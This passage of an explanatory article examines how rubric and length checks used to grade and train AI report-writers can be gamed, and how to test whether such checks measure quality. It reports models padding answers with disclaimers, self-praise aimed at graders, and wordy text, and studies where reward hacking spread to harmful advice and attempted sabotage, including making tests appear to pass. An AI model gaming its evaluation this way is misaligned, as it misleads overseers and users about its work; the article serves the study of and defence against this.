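The rubrics fit this pattern. A language model sorted their 12,956 criteria by whether they rewarded including something (presence-based) or avoiding errors or other faults (absence-based). Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, absence-based criteria carried 8.6%, and 1.1% fitted neither group. Training raised the share of presence-based criteria that the answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

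The biggest gains came on the criteria that take the least knowledge to satisfy:

| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| A mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A clear style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
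| No factual errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Nothing that the rubric rules out | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

A model can add "consult your doctor" to almost any medical answer, but stating that blood plasma increases faster than red cells in pregnancy requires specific medical knowledge. The trained model added many more disclaimers, yet the panel rated its answers slightly less safe.

Training with the stronger grader still lowered the overall rating much less than training with the weak one. In a comparison of all four trained models, the rating fell by 2.26 points in medicine with the weak grader and 0.95 with the stronger one. In science, the drops were 1.65 and 0.31.

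Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical model on HealthBench, a separate set of health questions with physician-written rubrics. Answers there grew by 1.7 times, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24. The researchers link the milder result to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, in which absence-based criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. But those rubrics weren't used in training, so their balance can't explain why the answers grew less or why graders that never saw the rubrics rated them less harshly. The difference more likely comes from the questions.

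### How far to trust the ratings

The graders without the rubric were instructed to score a long list with several errors lower than a shorter, fully accurate answer. This is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it makes these graders more likely to prefer the shorter original.

The rating for factual correctness also depends on the number of wrong claims, not the share of claims that are wrong. An answer with one or two wrong claims gets about 5, and one with five or more gets 1. A long answer will therefore score lower than a short one even if its claims are just as reliable.

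When the model answered the same question at successive stages of training, the answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to contain more wrong claims (a correlation of 0.20). But the correlation with the share of claims that were wrong was almost exactly zero. This suggests that errors increased mainly because the answers made more claims. For a patient acting on the advice, the number of errors may still matter more than the rate.

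No human compared the two models' answers. Experts had marked other answers in medicine and science, and each panel model's grades matched theirs moderately well, scoring 79 to 81 on a 100-point measure that weighs passes and fails equally. GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger training grader, scored 80, so its grades matched the experts' about as well as the panel's did. The panel rejected 15% to 28% of the credits it gave, but some of those credits may have been correct.

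The analysis of rubric types is also correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the model with rebalanced rubrics, the obvious test of their explanation. They trained each version only once, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of the smaller gaps.

### Removing a limit on length

In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) directly compared training with and without a length limit. They trained models to write how-to instructions with a fixed number of steps. An automated grader failed any answer with a mistake serious enough to prevent success. One set of instructions for selling a share of an apartment failed because it left out the 30 days that the co-owners have to make an offer.

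The reward had three parts: whether the answer passed, whether it had the right number of steps, and how close it came to the length of a reference answer. In preliminary runs, the researchers left out the length reward.

| Model | Training | Score | Length compared with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | With length reward | 43.52 | 1.01 |
| | Without length reward | 54.41 | 1.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | With length reward | 48.62 | 1.00 |
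| | Without length reward | 67.00 | 1.53 |

Before training, the models scored 30.29 and 38.52. Without the length reward, the 8-billion-parameter model almost matched GPT-5's score of 67.99 on the same benchmark. The small model had probably not become nearly as good as GPT-5.

Length alone can explain most of the increase in scores. In seven other sets of model outputs, Chang and colleagues found that each extra percentage point of length relative to the reference was associated with 1.5% higher odds of passing. If that relationship holds for larger differences, the length increases in the table would raise the scores from 43.52 to about 56 and from 48.62 to about 68. The scores actually rose to 54.41 and 67.00.

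This still doesn't prove that the extra text was padding. The researchers did find in early experiments that they could raise scores by making the same instructions wordier while trying to add no information. But the grader also fails instructions that are too vague to follow. One recipe for glazed nuts failed because it omitted the cooking times and heat settings, which a longer answer might have included. Human ratings of the longer answers would help show how much of the gain came from better instructions.

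The improvement with the length reward is easier to trust because the answers stayed about as long as the references and most of the gain remained when other models did the grading. The 4-billion-parameter model's score rose by 13.2 points with the grader used in training and by about 9 points with both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Text that praises itself

Models can also pad their output with text aimed at the grader. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a Chinese creative writing model with a conventional reward model, which gives each text a single score. The trained model often followed its writing with an explanation of how well the text met the user's requirements. These explanations made up 22% of its output.

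The researchers trained a second model with a grader that compares two texts and writes a critique before scoring them. The second model's answers were about 31% shorter, and explanations made up less than 5% of them. The researchers also changed the training algorithm, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new grader.

On the team's main test of creative writing, the conventional reward model had picked the text people preferred 64.7% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the new grader. A grader's accuracy on existing texts is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work in training, where the model can learn to produce whatever the grader overrates.

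The researchers saw the first model's answers become largely unreadable during training, yet it had the highest score of any model in the comparison on WritingBench, a public benchmark that uses automated grading, with 8.87 out of 10. The team's own evaluation model scored it much lower than the second model, 2.83 against 3.84.

Jia and colleagues had people compare only a later pair of models, both of which had first learned from example answers. The model trained with the new grader had a small advantage, with 28 wins, 18 losses and 120 ties.

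### A line count that did not lead to simple padding

Rewarding a crude feature of a response's form can work well. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) had a language model write 50 reward functions and tested each by training a small model on school maths problems. The best one counted the non-empty lines in the model's reasoning, giving 3 points for three or more, 2 for two and 1 for one, and subtracting a point if the reasoning was missing.

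The model trained with the line count in its reward reached 64.9% accuracy on the test problems, compared with 43.8% for a model trained without it. The researchers then checked the first model's reasoning for padding, which the reward could have encouraged. The reasoning averaged 6.1 lines, about twice what the model needed for full marks. Correct answers had more lines than wrong ones (6.5 against 5.5), and more of their lines contained arithmetic (63% against 51%). If the model had been adding filler to collect the reward, the lines would probably have been less closely related to correctness.

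Two features of the reward probably helped. It stopped rising at three lines, so a fourth line added nothing to it, and once every answer in a group had three lines, the count had no effect on training. Other rewards also checked the format and the final answer, with 3 points for an exact answer and a loss of 1.5 for a clearly wrong one, so writing more lines was worthwhile only if it didn't make the answer worse.

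Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that the check doesn't rule out subtler hacks. It doesn't compare the number of lines with that of a model trained without the reward, so it can't show whether the reward made the reasoning longer. A model could also pad its reasoning with needless arithmetic. The improvement is probably overstated, because the researchers chose the best of 50 rewards by their results on the same test problems.

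Some of the gain may also come from putting answers where the scoring program looked for them. Searching the whole output for the answer instead raised accuracy from 58.5% to 67.7% for a model trained with three of the new rewards together, but by only two points for the line-count model.

### Length ranges and penalties

The length reward in *How2Everything* allows a range around the reference. If r is the answer's length divided by the reference's, then

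length reward = 1 if r is between 0.8 and 1.2  
length reward = exp(−5 × (|r − 1| − 0.2) / 0.8) otherwise

An answer at 1.34 times the reference length gets a length reward of 0.42, which is 0.58 less than an answer inside the range. To offset that, the extra length would have to raise the chance of passing the grader by 58 percentage points. In the experiment, the model that reached this average length without the length reward scored only 11 points higher, so padding under the limit would have lowered the total reward.

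A poorly chosen length range can ruin training. One of the rewards that Ahmadi and colleagues tested gave 3 points for reasoning between 100 and 400 characters long and took away 1 point for anything else. Accuracy fell to 9.4%. The range was the same for every problem, so a model lost a point for writing out a solution that needed 500 characters. Another reward gave its largest bonus to correct answers with no more than 30 words of reasoning. The model learned to guess the answer and write almost no reasoning, and accuracy fell to 3.0%.

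The range in *How2Everything* worked better partly because each task had its own reference answer, which an open-ended research task lacks.

A mild penalty needs less precise information. TikTok's search team added one to a model that rewrites users' search queries, as Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe in *CoRe*. They retrained the model every week, and after several months its queries had become wordier in ways that raised the reward. The new reward multiplies the original one by

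min(L_target / L, 1)^λ

where L is the query's length, L_target is the desired length and λ is a small number. Queries at or below the target lose nothing. If λ were 0.1, a query twice as long as the target would lose about 7% of its reward. A second penalty applies when the model runs into the length cap instead of finishing by itself.

Wen and colleagues noticed the problem because they tracked the length of the model's outputs, and how often it finished them, separately from the reward. The wordier model would have seemed to be improving if judged only by the reward and similar measures. A new version now goes live only if its reward on fresh data improves and the other measures stay within their normal range. Sixteen of 20 weekly updates passed.

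Length penalties and ranges control how much text a model writes but not what the text contains. A model can stay within a length limit by replacing a useful explanation with an easy disclaimer, or by dropping the evidence behind a finding to make room for another rubric item.

### Better criteria

Negative criteria deal with content more directly, because they can penalise a false claim or an irrelevant paragraph in a report of any length. In the ten-criterion example, suppose the developer gives the criterion about false claims a weight of 9, as much as all the others combined. The short, accurate answer then scores 13 / 18 = 0.72, and the padded one scores 7 / 18 = 0.39.

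But a blank answer scores 9 / 18 = 0.5 because it makes no false claims, so it would beat the padded answer. A very low minimum length, with a reward of zero for any answer below it, is enough to prevent this.

Negative criteria are also harder to write. A developer can list the facts a good answer should contain, but can't foresee every way an answer could be misleading or bloated. Negative criteria depend on a grader that can recognise a false claim, which is harder than recognising that a topic appears. A grader that wrongly flags correct sentences could push the model towards saying too little.

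Some researchers add criteria in response to what the model does. Mahmoud and colleagues report that He, Li and colleagues (2025) saw models write long self-evaluations to fool graders, and proposed criteria that penalise such tricks. *Writing-Zero* describes much the same behaviour.

Other researchers update the rubric throughout training. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) do this by comparing pairs of answers. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to research agents, updating the rubric as the model changes. If a model starts to fill its reports with disclaimers that a fixed rubric would keep rewarding, a new criterion can penalise them before they become common.

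An updated rubric can still miss a fault if the model that writes the new criteria doesn't classify it as one. Updating the rubric also makes progress harder to measure, since a score of 0.7 under this week's rubric may not mean the same as 0.7 under last week's. Developers therefore need a separate, fixed evaluation that never counts toward the reward.

### Stopping before the score misleads

Developers can also stop training before the training reward and the quality diverge too far. With GPT-4o mini as the grader, the medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training reward was still rising, so developers could not have detected the decline from it.

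Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that doesn't need another grader. They show the model the rubric and have it write answers, then compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as training teaches the model to satisfy the rubric. In all four main runs, they were closest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's rubric score.

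This signal can't reveal a bad rubric, though, because it measures how closely the model follows its rubric. With the stronger grader, the signal kept improving until the end of training, even though the panel preferred the original model when judging without seeing the rubric.

In the same experiment, the original medical model scored 0.75 by the panel's rubric judgements when it could see the rubric. The model trained with the weak grader never scored above 0.38 without seeing it. If the developer knows what a particular report must contain, putting the list in the prompt may be far more effective than training on it. But a high rubric score doesn't show that the answers are good, and no one rated their quality independently of the rubric.

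### Effects beyond the rewarded task

Learning to exploit a score may also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on more than a thousand examples of gaming the evaluation in harmless tasks, such as writing poems and simple functions. The models then exploited scoring methods in new settings. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 also gave harmful responses on unrelated subjects, including encouraging a user to poison her husband. These models learned by imitating written examples rather than by discovering exploits during reinforcement learning.

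MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) came closer to ordinary training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Their model learned to cheat on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training and later attempted sabotage in other work. Telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable prevented most of the wider harm. The cheating was blatant. For example, the model made a program exit early so that its tests appeared to pass. A model that gradually learns to write longer reports because they score better may not change in the same way, and neither experiment tested whether it does.

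## How to test whether a check measures quality

The experiments so far used other people's tasks and models, so they can't show whether a particular team's 800-word minimum works on its own reports. The team can test this by having experts grade a few hundred reports, as long as the sample includes reports that the check rejected.

### Grading a sample without the check's result

The team first draws a sample of reports that passed and a sample of reports that failed. Without the failures, it can't count the good reports that the check rejects. If a check rejects one report in ten, a random sample will contain few rejected reports, so it makes sense to sample the two groups separately and weight the results afterwards.

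Experts then grade each report without knowing whether it passed the check. They can still see its length, which may sway them, as it seems to have swayed the lawyers in *JudgmentBench*. Scoring each report alone and asking a concrete question, such as whether a client could act on it, should reduce this influence. Two experts should grade some of the same reports, because how closely they agree shows how reliable the grades are.

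The grades give three figures:

- the false-pass rate, which is the share of bad reports that pass
- the false-rejection rate, which is the share of good reports that fail
- the within-task correlation between word count and the experts' scores

The correlation requires at least two reports on each of many tasks. The team subtracts the task's average length from each report's length and the task's average score from its score, then correlates the differences. Four invented reports show why this matters:

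| Task | Words | Expert score |
|---|---|---|
| Market analysis | 2,000 | 8 |
| | 2,400 | 7 |
| Incident summary | 600 | 5 |
| | 900 | 4 |

Length and score have a correlation of 0.85 across all four reports, but the correlation within tasks is −0.99 because the longer report on each task has the lower score.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found a milder version of this gap in an automated grader. GPT-5's scores for answers to 5,000 prompts correlated at 0.47 with reference scores overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. When GPT-5 picked the best of four answers to a prompt, it achieved 21% of a perfect grader's improvement over random choice.

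### Altering reports in known ways

The team can then change one thing in a report and see whether the result moves in the right direction.

| Alteration | Measure of quality | 800-word minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Add unrelated text | Should fall | May change from fail to pass |
| Add on-topic text with no new content | Should not rise | May change from fail to pass |
| Delete an analysis | Should fall | Changes only if the report drops below 800 words |
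| Change a fact | Should fall | No change |

The definition of a word count already determines the last column, so the test is more informative for an automated grader or a score that combines several checks.

*BabelJudge* (2026) offers ready-made alterations that cut off the end, shuffle sentences, change numbers, remove names and repeat sentences. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) also includes changes that should not affect the grade, such as a new layout or a paraphrase. A grader needs to be tested on both damaging and harmless changes, because a grader that lowers the score after any edit would pass a test with only damaging ones.

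Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, provide a good model for such a test. They work for an assessment company and tested its automated scoring system on 545 short answers in which students explained how they would handle a hypothetical situation. They chose answers from across the score range, and simulations had shown that 500 would be enough for a precise estimate.

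| Text added to each answer | Average words | Average score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 |
| A copy of the answer | 107 | 2.82 |
| A restatement of the scenario | 96 | 3.12 |
| A stock phrase about being respectful | 66 | 3.28 |

Restating the scenario adds on-topic text but no new content. It made the answers 77% longer without affecting the score, whereas some graders in Soumik's experiment clearly favoured on-topic filler. These answers were very short, so a team with long reports would need to run its own test.

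The test also needs two controls. One is to grade the unaltered reports twice, as Wang and colleagues did in their deletion and padding tests. The other is to check that each edit had its intended effect. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) warns that altering a wordy answer can leave its central fact intact, in which case an unchanged score is correct. For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), six graduate students compared 250 answers edited for verbosity with the originals to check that the edits had not damaged the facts, logic or completeness.

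### Repeating the test when models write to pass

A check may do well in these tests only because no model was writing to meet it. The team should run the same tasks again with the requirement in the prompt, and with retries if its pipeline uses them. If it trains a model on the check, it should test that model too. Experts should then grade the old and new reports in mixed order. If the pass rate rises but the grades don't, the extra passes aren't evidence of better reports.

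### A worked example

Suppose a research agent writes 2,000 reports a month, and an 800-word minimum rejects 200 of them. Experts grade 150 of the passing reports and find that 108 (72%) are good. They also grade 100 of the rejected reports:

| Length | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Under 200 words | 0 | 30 |
| 200 to 799 words | 60 | 10 |

Scaling these samples up to the whole month gives an estimate of 1,416 good reports, of which the check rejects 120 (8%), and 584 bad ones, of which it passes 504 (86%). Good reports are only 1.06 times as likely to pass as bad ones, so passing the check is almost no evidence of quality.

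The minimum could still be useful as a filter. If a bad report that passes wastes an hour of a reader's time, and a good report that fails takes 20 minutes to recover, the costs are:

| Minimum | Good reports rejected | Bad reports passed | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 words | 120 | 504 | 544 hours |
| 200 words | 0 | 524 | 524 hours |
| None | 0 | 584 | 584 hours |

A 200-word minimum does the least harm overall. The 800-word minimum stops 20 more bad reports but rejects 120 good ones, so it is worth keeping only if passing a bad report is more than six times as harmful as rejecting a good one. Here it is three times as harmful.

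The 1,800 reports that already pass don't affect this choice, because they would pass under all three rules. A team deciding only whether to lower a minimum can therefore start with the rejected reports, which are usually far fewer.

Next, the team runs 200 new tasks, once with "at least 800 words" in the prompt and once without. The instruction raises the number of reports that pass from 180 to 198, but lowers the number that experts call good from 142 to 128. The report goes from good to bad on 22 tasks and from bad to good on eight. If the instruction made no difference to quality, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time.

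The team lowers the minimum from 800 words to 200 and removes the number from the prompt. It would have kept the minimum at 800 if more than a quarter of the rejected reports with at least 200 words had been bad. It would have dropped the check if another test already caught the very short reports.

### Whether automated graders can replace the experts

This example requires 650 expert grades, which take 325 hours at half an hour each. An automated grader would require much less expert time, but its grades have to agree with experts' grades on long documents.

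Chen and colleagues tested this in June 2026 with LongJudgeBench, a benchmark of long outputs with expert judgements. It includes the 200 research reports from *DeepResearch Bench*, with scores from three experts, and the 640 newer reports. The newer reports keep their original layout, and experts scored them on logical structure, presentation and bias. A grader's accuracy is how often its choice of the better of two reports on the same task matched the experts' choice. The table gives the average accuracy of eight graders.

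| Reports | No guidance | With a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 200 research reports | 55% | 71% |
| 640 reports with original layout | 42% | 48% |

The experts agreed with one another on 68.44% of pairs from the 200 reports. That figure isn't directly comparable with the graders' 71%, so the two don't show that the graders are as good as an expert. The graders were compared with the average of three experts' scores, which is steadier than one expert's opinion. With a rubric, the graders' rank correlations with the experts on these reports were between 0.41 and 0.55.

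The best combination of model and guidance averaged 67% across all the benchmark's tasks, which also include surveys, creative writing and medical reviews. Only 12 of the 32 combinations exceeded 60%.

Tied scores may explain some of the low figures, because a tie counts as wrong when the experts prefer one report. In one of Landesberg's tests, GPT-5 gave the same score to both answers in 60% of pairs. Asking it to compare the answers directly reduced ties to 4% and raised the share of the possible improvement it achieved from 21% to 61%.

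In a direct comparison, the order of the reports can affect the verdict. When Chen and colleagues swapped the order, graders gave contradictory verdicts on 21% to 56% of pairs of medical reviews. A team should run every comparison in both orders and treat a contradiction as a tie.

Some failures are specific to long documents. One user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The report had about 12,000 tokens on simulation in general but only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the experts gave it 5.87. In another case, the same grader confused two streaming technologies with similar names and gave 8.85 to a report mostly about the wrong one. The experts gave that report 5.37.

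Some prompts were too long for the grader once they included the reports, a rubric and reference material. Graders also refused to score some reports involving criminal law. But length alone did not consistently lower accuracy. On the 200 research reports, four strong graders were more accurate on the second-shortest quarter than on the shortest or longest quarter.

*DEER* found better agreement between graders and experts on 45 reports, each rated by two experts. Five graders had an average correlation of 0.63 with the experts when they judged overall quality without detailed criteria. The correlation rose to 0.73 when they had detailed criteria and a specialist's notes on what each report should contain. The correlation between the two experts was 0.81. The notes take expert time too, but a team can reuse them for every report on the same task.

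A rubric helps only if the grader applies it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for health answers without changing the answers. The grader's verdict should have reversed every time, but it reversed in only 16.8% of pairs with answers from Gemma and 32.2% of pairs with answers from Llama.

An automated grader can reasonably score reports that experts haven't graded if it agrees with the experts within tasks and passes the alteration tests. Its grades shouldn't be the only evidence for a minimum length, because it may favour long reports.

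### Separate scores for redundancy and factual support

A single quality score can hide padding, because a grader may reward a repetitive report for its coverage. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* introduces DeepResearch-ReportEval, which scores redundancy and factual support separately from quality. For redundancy, a grader compares pairs of paragraphs and scores each pair from 0 (almost all repeated) to 4 (almost no repetition). For factual support, the grader compares each claim with the cited web page and scores it 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. The report's redundancy score is the average over pairs, and its factual support score is the average over claims.

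Three experts also scored 120 reports. The automated scores differed from the experts' average by 0.72 points for quality and 0.31 for redundancy, both on four-point ranges, and by 0.29 for factual support, on a two-point range. The differences would probably be larger on other reports, because the researchers adjusted the grader's instructions until its scores matched the experts' on these 120. Even these differences are large for judging a single report, since the best and worst of four commercial systems were only 0.56 points apart in average redundancy score.

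The researchers also asked experts to rank three reports on each of 120 requests, and the automated ranking matched theirs 61.11% of the time. That is 220 out of 360, so they probably counted each report's place separately, in which case random guessing would match about a third of the places.

Averaging over pairs makes the redundancy score easy to game. Suppose the body of a report consists of 20 different paragraphs, each printed twice. Its 40 paragraphs form

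40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs

and only 20 of those pairs are identical. If the other 760 score 4, the report averages 3.90 out of 4 even though half of it is repetition. Scoring each paragraph by its closest match would give the same report 0. The number of pairs also makes the full comparison expensive, so the researchers compared at most 30 pairs per report. They left out the first and last paragraphs, where some repetition is normal, so padding there goes unpenalised.

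The factual-support score covers only claims with citations. If a report has ten supported claims and ten unsupported ones, all cited, deleting the citations from the unsupported claims raises the share with full support from 50% to 100%. A claim also counts once for each source it cites, so an agent can improve its average by citing five pages for an obvious fact. The grader must judge by the cited page alone, so a false claim copied from an unreliable website gets full marks.

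*DEER* closes part of this gap by checking some claims that have no citation of their own. Its program splits the report into claims and identifies the earlier sentences each one depends on. Each claim is assigned those sentences' citations, and a grader checks it against the relevant passages. With the settings the researchers chose, the program found 91% of the claims that human annotators identified. Its verdicts on whether sources supported the claims scored 87 on F1, a measure out of 100 that accounts for both false alarms and misses.

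Checking 1,000 claims cost $0.95, compared with $12.84 for having the grader check each claim separately against the full source, and the F1 was the same. A full *DEER* evaluation costs about $0.50 to $1 per report. The check still misses claims with no traceable source. *DEER* also scores evidence coverage and source reliability, which should reduce the reward for leaving out sources or citing poor ones.

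Human checking is much slower. *DeepFact* (2026) reports that one research report can contain hundreds of verifiable statements, and that a single difficult claim can take hours to check. Checkers also became slower and less reliable when a claim was even slightly outside their field. An expert could check the few claims the reader's decision depends on, plus a random sample of the rest. If 5% of a report's claims are false, a random sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one.

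### Faults that surface checks catch reliably

Some faults are purely matters of form, and a simple program can detect them in every report at almost no cost:

| Fault | Test |
|---|---|
| Empty output | Count the visible characters and require a very low minimum |
| Truncation | See whether the model stopped at its token limit, or look for a closing section |
| Unreadable data | Open the file with the software that will use it |
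| Missing files | Compare the delivered files with a list of expected ones |

These tests work better than a high minimum word count because they check for the fault directly. If a 2,000-word report stops at a random point, an 800-word minimum catches it only 40% of the time. Checking whether the model reached its token limit catches every report that the limit cut short, regardless of length.

Retries are also safer for these faults, as long as the schema includes a value that means there was nothing to find. A program that checks for missing files can't detect wrong data in the files that exist, so someone still has to check the contents.

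The same tests are useful for an automated grader's output. If a report is too long for the grader or the grader refuses to score it, the program can detect the missing score and send the report to a person.
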